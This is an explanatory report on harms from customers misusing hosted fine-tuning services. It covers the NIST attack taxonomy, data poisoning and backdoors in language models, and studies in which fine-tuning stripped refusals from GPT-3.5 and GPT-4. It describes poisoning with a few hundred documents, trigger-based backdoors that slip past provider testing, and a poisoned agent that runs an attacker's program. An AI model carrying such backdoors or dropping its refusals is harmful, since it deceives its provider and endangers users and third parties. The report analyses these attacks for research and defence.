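# Who and what is harmed when a customer misuses a hosted fine-tuning service

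## Fine-tuning services, and what counts as an asset or a victim

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A fine-tuning service is a hosted product that lets a customer fine-tune an AI company's language model without holding a copy of it. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour they want, and the company trains a private version of the model on them and runs it. In this report, the provider is the company, the base model is its shared original model, and the tuned model is the customer's private version.

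Most advertised uses of fine-tuning are routine, such as producing summaries in a fixed format or giving a chatbot a consistent tone, but training can instil bad behaviour as readily as good. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune versions of GPT-4 that answered harmful requests, gave out private email addresses, spread misinformation about a politician and put malicious links into code. The potential victims differed from case to case, and an attacker often hurts someone other than the party whose system they tamper with.

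### From uploaded examples to a private model

According to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide to the service on its Foundry platform, the customer first writes example conversations, each with a system message (a standing instruction that gives the model its role), something a user might ask, and the answer the model should give. The guide's sample file trains a chatbot named Clippy to give answers that are both accurate and sarcastic. Training requires at least ten examples. Microsoft suggests 50 good ones for a first attempt and hundreds or thousands for a serious one, while Google Cloud accepts up to ten million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models.

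Next the customer uploads the file and the provider checks it. Microsoft's software confirms that the file has the right format and text encoding and is under 512 MB. OpenAI added a moderation filter to GPT-4 fine-tuning to block harmful datasets, and it stopped some of those that Pelrine and colleagues submitted. A provider can also test the resulting model. When a Microsoft customer pauses a job partway through, the partly trained model becomes available only after safety evaluations.

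If the file passes, the provider trains the model, which takes minutes to hours at Microsoft. A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them to bring its answers closer to those in the file. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which instead leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, and training changes only those. Because the base model doesn't change, many customers can share it, each with a private correction.

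Finally, the customer deploys the tuned model on the provider's computers and reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer can keep the model for private use or build it into a website, a phone app or a company's help desk, and that choice greatly affects who gets hurt.

### What the customer controls and what the provider keeps

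Customers control much of how the tuned model turns out. They write every training example, choose the base model and the training method, and set how many times training runs through the file and how large each adjustment is. Microsoft also lets them retrain a tuned OpenAI model on new data. Customers also decide who can talk to the tuned model.

The provider keeps the weights of the base and tuned models, the machines and the checks, and it can shut the models off. A tuned GPT-4.1 mini would become useless once OpenAI retired the base model, and the money spent on it would be wasted. A customer asked about this on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

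*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of access that an attacker may have around fine-tuning. An attacker may slip bad samples into training data, read and edit the weights directly, publish a malicious add-on for others to download, or use a hosted service. According to the paper, an attacker using a hosted service can only upload data and observe the model's outputs. That is much less access than anyone has to an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. The owner of an open-weight model has no uploads to check and cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

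### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which it opened in August 2023 for GPT-3.5. Thousands of organisations have used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI's email to developers pointed to its newest models, which need less fine-tuning.

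Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, that happens on 14 January 2027, about a week after the last training jobs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that Pelrine and colleagues attacked. As a result, outside researchers can no longer repeat those experiments on the same models.

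Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft advertised itself as the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. Under Microsoft's schedule in force in June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 models until at least April 2027 and run the tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, training ended when the base model retired in October 2026. Microsoft also lists GPT-5, in a private preview, and four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

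Google, by contrast, is expanding its fine-tuning services. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning on example answers became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud has also offered a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning since about September. In that method, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of example answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

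Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells fine-tuning through its Bedrock platform. The models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* include Amazon's own Nova family, several of Meta's Llama models from versions 3.1 to 3.3, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Bedrock added reinforcement fine-tuning on 3 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning*, 2025). At Bedrock and at Microsoft, one company often owns the base model while another runs the service, so the two share the provider's role.

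Tinker, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, is an awkward case because it trains models on its own machines, like the other services, but lets customers download them, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. Thinking Machines cannot switch off a model once a customer has downloaded it, so its position is close to that of any company that gives its weights away. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Tinker's general release in December 2025, with support for open-weight models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3-VL. In July 2026 the company added its own first model, Inkling, which is also open-weight, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

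Many of the models that customers can tune are a generation or more behind the best models the same companies sell. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Carbon ten days before it opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning. This somewhat limits what a hostile customer can get out of a service, though the limit rises each time a provider opens a newer model to tuning.

### The parties, and what each can lose

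Suppose a company tunes a model and builds a homework app on it. The company is the customer. A pupil who types questions into the app is a downstream user, meaning someone who uses a product the customer built on the tuned model. If the pupil has the app write a cruel story about a classmate and passes it round, the classmate is a third party, who uses neither the service nor the app but is harmed by what the model produced. The other parties are the provider and its other customers, who have their own private models on the same base model and perhaps on the same machines.

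Distinguishing customers from their downstream users can affect who loses access when a provider enforces its policies. Since 11 November 2026, Google Cloud has let companies that resell Gemini, or build apps for many users on it, attach an anonymous label for each user to that user's requests, so that Google can trace a policy violation to an individual. Google says this is meant to help prevent enforcement against the customer's entire project. Without the label, one abusive user could cause the customer and everyone else who relies on its app to lose access.

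An asset is something of value that an attack can damage, such as a secret, a reputation, a person's safety, or a rule that people have so far kept. The victim is the person or organisation that bears the loss from that damage.

Misuse of a fine-tuning service can attack one party's asset and hurt someone else. Providers publish a usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do with a model, and support it with refusal training, which makes the model decline forbidden requests. A customer might fine-tune a model until it no longer refuses, and then have it write threatening letters to a neighbour. The customer has attacked the provider's refusal training, but the letters frighten the neighbour, who may never have heard of the provider. The provider and the neighbour suffer separate losses, and either loss can occur without the other. The provider's rule is still broken if the customer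 never posts the letters, and the neighbour would be just as frightened by letters the customer wrote by hand, though the provider would then lose nothing.

### NIST's four goals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explicitly covers fine-tuning services and sorts attacks on generative AI by four attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fall short of its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted information that is part of the system, such as its training data, its weights or the documents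 it can consult. In misuse enablement, the attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as refusal training.

The taxonomy separately lists what an attacker can do: control some of the training data, send queries, alter documents that the model will read, or control the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues put public fine-tuning APIs under "model control", next to openly accessible weights. Li and colleagues say the customer of a hosted service can only upload data and observe the results. The two accounts are compatible because the customer changes the model's weights, which is a form of control, but never sees them. Pelrine and colleagues call this intermediate access "gray-box".

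One attack in the taxonomy, fine-tuning circumvention, is specific to this kind of model control. It removes refusals or other safety measures built into the model itself. The diagram of attacks on generative AI places it under misuse, but the index of numbered attack types at the front omits it because it was added recently. The index's only entry under misuse is prompt injection, an attack made through the input given to a model.

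Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's objectives by "the system properties they seek to violate", so all four goals name properties of a system. The definitions do mention people, since other users lose access in an availability breakdown and owners restrict their models partly to prevent harm to others. But the taxonomy does not sort goals by who is harmed, and for misuse it leaves open which kinds a developer wants to prevent. An engineer can use it to decide which part of a system to defend, but an attack's category does not show who was hurt.

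### One service, different victims

In the experiments of Pelrine and colleagues, first posted in December 2023 and revised in August 2024, the main threat model (the assumption about who attacks, and how) is a malicious developer, a customer of the service who deliberately exploits the fine-tuning API. In two of the experiments, on removing refusals and disclosing email addresses, the developer uses the tuned model directly, and nobody else has to see it. In the other two, on misinformation and malicious links, the developer trains the model for other people to use, and those end users are the target.

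Removing refusals is misuse enablement. Extracting email addresses falls under two goals. The developer gets private information from the training data, which is a privacy compromise, by undoing GPT-4's normal refusal to disclose it, which is misuse enablement. The other two experiments look like integrity violations, in which a system misperforms against its intended objectives. But the developer trained the model to mislead people, so when it does, it fails only by the standards of the provider or of the end user who trusted its answers. The question of whose objectives count hardly comes up when an outsider attacks a system, because the owner and the users want roughly the same thing from it.

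Knowing who uses the tuned model helps identify the victims, but people who never use it can be victims too. A chatbot that makes false claims about a politician deceives the reader and also wrongs the politician, who may never find out. A developer who is the model's only user can still have victims, because the email addresses belong to other people.

Pelrine and colleagues also mention a case where the customer is innocent. If a company trains its model on conversations with its users, one of those users can plant bad examples that make the model misbehave. The customer is then a victim of data poisoning, an older kind of attack.

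## Classical data poisoning, where the model's owner is the victim

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to make someone else's model misbehave. The attacker is typically an outsider with no access to the owner's computers and no control over how the model is trained. The attack works because many owners collect data from places where strangers can add to it. For example, a security company may gather malware by leaving decoy computers online for criminals to infect, and the criminals choose what to send.

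Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) later showed how to calculate the most damaging example to add to the training data of a support vector machine, a program that sorts items into two classes by drawing a boundary between them.

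In its experiments the classifier had to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, after training on 100 images. The attacker adds one image with a false label, x_c, and chooses it to maximise

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k · f(x_k)).

Here the x_k are 500 other images that the attacker uses for testing, y_k is the correct label of each (+1 or −1), and f is the scoring rule the classifier learns once x_c is in its training set. A term is zero when the classifier gets an image right by a large enough margin, and it grows as the score moves toward the wrong label. The attacker starts with a real image, flips its label, and alters the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises L fastest.

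In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label without altering the image did less damage. But the training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it, and the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the rest of the data. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the data, and they present their result as a worst case.

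The classifier's owner and anyone else who relies on it get wrong answers. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under availability breakdown, presumably because a classifier that is wrong so often is no longer reliable. An owner who checks the classifier on clean images will at least notice the problem. A backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, is harder to notice because an owner who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test for it.

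### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models learn from text on the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that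 amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until it reached the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text didn't protect them.

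The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more in fine-tuning than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

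In their GPT-3.5 experiment, Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker like a hostile contractor, who slips examples into a company's fine-tuning data. The company would then be the victim of poisoning. But the researchers uploaded the file themselves, as customers, and a hostile customer could upload the same file without poisoning anyone's data.

The study has important limits. The team tested fairly simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining (the first, long stage of training on web text) survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant.

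In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train the models to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made a model download and run an attacker's program when it processed a file path containing a certain company's name. After the clean training, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%.

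Counting one success in 32 tries is generous to the attacker, although Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed model will encounter the trigger many times. The choice of trigger also mattered a lot. With a rare string of symbols in place of the file path, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have alerted the owner. The 0.1% in this study is 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents' worth. Some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

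Bigger models were more vulnerable in that study, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then trained the models on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two results may not conflict. A general preference affects a model's answers whenever the topic comes up, so later training may weaken it more easily than a response to a trigger that the clean data hardly ever contains. Graf and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those in the other study, at 1.3 billion parameters or fewer.

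Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would enter a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents got through the filters that developers use to clean their data. Together, these rates imply that an attempt on a given page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. To get 250 documents into a training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

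At least one person has done something like this to a commercial model. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text, without DeepSeek's consent, in public code repositories that the Chinese company used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

### When the hired trainer is the attacker

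In 2017, training a large neural network took weeks on expensive hardware, and many organisations paid someone else to do it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest trainer could do to such a client. The client supplies a dataset and a network design, and the trainer returns the finished weights. The client doesn't fully trust the trainer, so it keeps some images back, tests the network on them, and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer therefore has to deliver a network that passes this test but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chooses.

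Gu and colleagues built several of these for reading American traffic signs. The trigger was a mark about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. On unmarked signs the three backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honest one, so a client would have had little reason to send them back. But they read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around and took the note down afterwards.)

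The backdoor partly survived further training. After retraining on clean images of Swedish signs, one backdoored network scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A company that had never dealt with the dishonest trainer could download such a network from a public repository and get the backdoor with it.

The trainer in these experiments planted the backdoor by adding marked, mislabelled images to the training set, much as an outside poisoner would. The trainer deceives the client, and if a car using the network drives through a stop sign, it could hurt its passengers or anyone else at the junction.

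A fine-tuning service has the same division of labour, and its customers mostly take the provider's honesty for granted. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a provider could cheat, as possibilities rather than observed cases. A client might pay for three passes through 100,000 examples and get one pass through 50,000, which is a sixth of the training. The provider might start from a cheaper base model than the one on the invoice, or later answer the client's requests with a cheaper model. A malicious employee could add a backdoor to the training data and remove the evidence after training.

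Most of these are forms of overcharging, where the client loses money and gets a weaker model. Only the malicious employee's attack closely resembles the one in *BadNets*. But the client of a hosted service is in a worse position than the client in that 2017 paper, who received the weights and could examine them.

Jin and colleagues propose an audit as a remedy. During training, the provider records the model's intermediate states and gives the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The customer later picks some stretches of the training, and protected hardware on the provider's side recomputes them and compares the results. Cheating goes undetected if it occurs only in stretches the customer never picks, but this becomes less likely as the customer checks more. The audit protects only the customer. If a customer uploads malicious examples, even a perfect audit will just confirm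 that the provider trained on them faithfully.

### The three arrangements side by side

| | Outsider poisons an owner's data | Trainer cheats its client | Client misuses its trainer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the data** | The owner, partly from sources that the outsider can write to | The client, though the trainer can add or skip examples | The client |
| **Who trains the model** | The owner | The trainer | The trainer, here the provider |
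| **Who controls the result** | The owner | The client, if it receives the weights; in a hosted service the trainer still runs the model | The client decides what the model does and who can use it; the provider holds the weights and can shut it off |
| **Whom the attack deceives** | The owner and the model's users | The client and the model's users | The provider, if the client hides its purpose, and sometimes downstream users |
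| **Whom it hurts** | The owner and people who rely on the model | The client and people who rely on the model | The provider, downstream users or third parties, depending on the use |

The owner of a poisoned model doesn't get the model they wanted, and neither does a client who pays for a model that is trained dishonestly. But a customer who tunes a model for malicious purposes gets what they wanted. If someone tunes a model to write threatening letters and it writes them well, the training has worked as the customer intended.

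In classical data poisoning, the model's owner is the victim, so the owner has a reason to look for the problem and can test the model, discard it and train another. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service may run the same kinds of test, but wants the harmful behaviour they reveal. The provider therefore has to look for it, and has to check whether the model's behaviour is allowed, which an accuracy test won't show. If the provider deletes the model, the customer still wants one and may try again.

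It also changes how much the attacker has to hide. An outside poisoner needs the model to behave normally most of the time, or the owner won't deploy it, so Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both checked that their poisoned models still worked well without the trigger. A customer who is the model's only user doesn't need a trigger, but one who is targeting downstream users has something to hide from them and may well want a backdoor.

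### Whose objectives define integrity?

In NIST's taxonomy, an integrity violation makes a system fail at its "intended objectives", but the definition doesn't specify whose objectives those are. With a fine-tuning service, the provider, the customer and the downstream user may have different objectives.

Suppose a customer tunes a model to recommend a worthless investment and puts it on a website that offers financial advice. The model does exactly what the customer intended, but it fails by the objectives of the downstream user, who came for honest advice. It also fails by the provider's objectives, since the provider presumably forbids fraud. If the same customer tunes another model to write threatening letters and keeps it private, that model has no downstream user, so it violates only the provider's objectives.

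The provider's objectives would cover both cases, but they have to be read narrowly, as its usage policy, because a fine-tuning service exists so that customers can replace the provider's choices with their own. Microsoft's sample chatbot, for example, is sarcastic although the base model wasn't, and nobody considers that a violation. On this reading, an integrity violation by a customer amounts to breaking the provider's rules, which overlaps heavily with what NIST already calls misuse enablement.

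Judging integrity by the customer's objectives is even less useful here, because it would mean a malicious customer could never commit an integrity violation with their own model, however many people it deceived.

That leaves the downstream user, whose objectives seem to fit best. Vassilev and colleagues lean this way when they warn that integrity violations let attackers exploit the trust that users and businesses place in these systems. On this reading, the investment chatbot is an integrity violation, while the private letter-writer is only misuse enablement. The reading still has a gap, because a downstream user who wants a forbidden answer and gets it has had their objectives met, whatever happens to other people afterwards.

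Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity without reference to objectives, as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. This clearly covers poisoned web pages and dishonest trainers, because in both cases someone changed the model without the owner's knowledge or permission. It is harder to apply to a malicious customer. The provider authorised fine-tuning in general and carried it out, but this particular use broke its rules. The customer knew about the change, though it may have been secret from everyone else. The definition therefore needs to specify whom a modification is secret from and who must authorise it. Their report is mainly about states, insiders and terrorists who tamper with the most advanced models, where the answer is usually obvious.

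"Integrity violation" can still apply to a maliciously tuned model, but only once someone has named the party whose objectives it fails.

### Honest customers with hostile users

Sometimes an honest customer fine-tunes a model on poisoned data. For example, the company behind a homework app might use past chats that a few pupils have deliberately filled with abuse. The fine-tuning service works as intended, but the company is in the same position as the owner of the poisoned classifier in 2012, and the pupils are the outsiders.

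A small amount of bad data may be enough to poison a model. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on files containing 60, 30 or 15 examples hostile to Hillary Clinton, and all three models gave strongly negative answers about her, even to neutral questions. In the smallest case, the hostile examples made up less than 0.7% of the file. They point out that this much could get into a company's training data by accident if a small fraction of its users happened to talk that way.

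*Optimus* (2025), a proposed defence against toxic language in fine-tuned chatbots, covers both deliberate and accidental poisoning. Attackers may pose as normal users of a chatbot that learns from recent conversations. Training data may also come from forums such as Reddit, where some of the talk is already toxic, so there can be victims without an attacker.

The best-known real case of data poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company both owned and ran. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Tay as an example of poisoning and reports that it began posting inflammatory tweets because of its exchanges with trolls. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

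Users may not even need to write the bad examples themselves. Some companies train their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) attacked a model using only these votes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it comes up. After hundreds of these interactions, a model with 7 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in quite different contexts. The method also worked for fake financial news and insecure code.

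To see how far this kind of training could go, Hillel and colleagues also put false claims directly into the training data, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ordinary users can't write to the training data directly, so these figures are an upper limit on what they could achieve. In this study the model's provider did the training, but a fine-tuning customer that trained on its users' votes would presumably run a similar risk.

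A customer can't count on data from its honest users to offset data from hostile ones. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference. A provider that looks only at the uploaded file may also close the customer's account, because it can't easily tell this customer from one that wrote the hostile examples on purpose.

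## GPT-4 with its refusals trained away: the provider's usage policy

When the customer is the attacker, the provider's usage policy is usually the first thing broken. In late 2023, two research teams acted as hostile customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test how much of the policy the models would still follow. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since scheduled for retirement, so their figures describe how those models behaved then.

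### Ten examples and twenty cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) came first, in October, two months after the service opened. To measure how well a model keeps to a policy, the researchers sorted the uses prohibited by OpenAI and Meta into 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and collected 30 requests for each. GPT-4 read the policy, the request and the model's answer, then scored the answer from 1 (the model declined) to 5 (the model did everything the user asked).

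Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 1.13 on these 330 requests, and 1.8% of its answers got a 5, the worst rating. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, it averaged 4.75, and 88.8% of its answers got a 5. Using a hundred examples raised that share only to 91.8%.

None of the test requests appeared in the training file, so the model had mostly stopped refusing rather than just memorised ten bad answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a later Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, suggests that GPT-3.5 could already write malware or hate speech, and that the fine-tuning removed what had held it back rather than adding new bad behaviour.

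### The GPT-4 experiment

GPT-4 was harder to attack because the moderation filter on its fine-tuning service rejected the openly harmful files that Pelrine and colleagues submitted, including one with only ten examples. The filter also blocked a file of 340 harmful examples that another team had used to break GPT-4's safeguards. But it let other files through, and some of the resulting models lost much of their refusal training.

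Pelrine and colleagues tested the models on 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An untuned GPT-4 scored the answers using Qi and colleagues' method and the text of OpenAI's prohibited uses. A score of 2 meant the model gave a warning or harmless generalities, and a 3 meant it engaged with the request without proper caution. A 4 meant the answer contained clearly prohibited content but fell short of what the user wanted, and a 5 meant the model fully complied.

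In the main test, each request included phrasing that made tuned models more likely to answer. Pelrine and colleagues also ran the requests without it.

| Model | Mean score, special phrasing | Answers scored 5, special phrasing | Mean score, plain request | Answers scored 5, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untuned | 1.07 | 0.8% | 1.01 | 0.0% |
| The tuned GPT-4 with the highest score in the main test | 4.6 | 80.8% | 1.22 | 3.5% |
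| Another tuned GPT-4 | 4.36 | 71.2% | 2.83 | 37.3% |

The top-scoring model fully complied with about 420 of the 520 requests in the main test, but with only about 18 when they were worded plainly. Untuned GPT-4 refused almost all of them with either wording, so a user needed both the fine-tuned model and the main test's wording to get most requests answered.

A hostile customer who uses the model in private will learn the phrasing, so 80.8% is the better guide to what that customer gets. For a downstream user who types an ordinary question, 3.5% is closer. A provider that tested the model with plain requests alone would also have seen something near 3.5%, and might have approved it. People who repeat the result can easily overlook the phrasing. *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), a summary for general readers, reports that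 the model responded to 81% of the requests and mentions the phrasing only in a footnote.

The team ran the same test on GPT-3.5, where the phrasing alone caused most of the increase in worst-rated answers. It raised the untuned model's share of these answers from 12.7% to 63.7%, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples then raised it to 89.6%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 therefore did less damage to OpenAI's safeguards, because users could already get such answers easily by changing the phrasing.

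These scores measure obedience to a policy and are a poor measure of danger. Bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work can still get a 5. Qi and colleagues concede that they assessed whether content was inappropriate, not how much harm it could do, which experts in each field would need to judge.

### Do tuned models still lose their refusals?

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano through their providers' own services. All three models became less safe. The paper's safety score is the share of answers that a separate judge model labels safe. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.62% to 54.04% on AdvBench, and from 96.97% to 52.12% on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues compiled in 2023.

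The tuned Gemini still gave a safe answer about half the time. The difference from GPT-4's 80.8% isn't evidence of progress, because the training, the judge and the wording of the requests all differed. The three models were also small and cheap. Google has since opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning, and a result for an older, smaller model doesn't establish how that one would behave.

Tests on open-weight models in Li and colleagues' 2026 survey support the same conclusion. Even harmless training data could weaken the safety of models trained to follow instructions. Defences rarely worked against attacks made at a different stage, such as when a defence applied before fine-tuning was tested against an attack carried out during it. On this evidence, providers have at best reduced the problem that Qi and colleagues reported three years earlier.

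### What has changed, and what hasn't

Qi and colleagues write the weights of the original model as θ and the change that fine-tuning makes as Δθ. Given m training examples, each with a system message s, a user's request u and a desired answer a, training looks for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), summed over i = 1 to m.

Here p is the probability that the model with weights θ + Δθ gives the desired answer. The sum shrinks as the desired answers become more likely. If those answers comply with harmful requests, the Δθ that minimizes the sum makes the model likely to comply.

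Fine-tuning changes only the customer's own model and leaves the shared base model as it was. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 and got it to comply with 80.8% of their requests, their private variant stopped following the provider's usage policy, but nobody else's GPT-4 became more likely to comply with such requests.

The usage policy still binds the customer, and OpenAI can still close the account of anyone who breaks it. The tuned model does not necessarily get worse at other tasks. Qi and colleagues found that their tuned models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on a few tasks. Among the open-weight models that Guo and colleagues tested, some became much worse at writing database queries while others barely changed, and the losses were larger on harder work such as mathematics.

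The provider loses its main means of enforcing the policy on a model that it still runs. Refusal training acts on every request as it arrives, without anyone at the company having to look. Once it's gone, the provider has to rely on slower methods, such as monitoring what the customer does with the model and switching it off. But it has to notice the misuse first, and a customer can make that difficult. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 with a backdoor. It gave worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of their test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they added the trigger. A provider that ran the standard test, without the trigger, would have found a model only slightly worse than the original.

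### Is a broken rule a harm in itself?

If a customer fine-tunes a model to write ransomware and uses the ransomware to extort a hospital, the hospital is clearly harmed. It's less clear whether the provider was already harmed when the training job finished, before anyone had sent the model a request.

One answer is that a usage policy can't itself be harmed and matters only because of the people it protects, so breaking it harms nobody unless it harms them. The policy's content gives this some support. The version that Pelrine and colleagues gave their judge bans malware and weapons development, but also dating apps, gambling, plagiarism, and tailored legal advice that no qualified person has reviewed. A customer whose tuned model gives a tenant sound but unreviewed advice about a lease has broken that policy, apparently without harming anyone.

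People who work in computer security tend to see a technical restriction as a property of the system, like a lock on a door, and getting past it as a breach whatever the intruder does next. NIST's definition of misuse enablement (Vassilev et al.) fits this view because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

The definition gives the security view only limited support, because it covers technical restrictions and not written policies. Someone who runs a gambling site on ordinary GPT-4 breaks the policy, but if the model never refuses, they haven't bypassed a technical restriction. Vassilev and colleagues are also classifying attackers' aims, so their definition implies that an attack can succeed before anyone is hurt, but not that the success is itself a harm.

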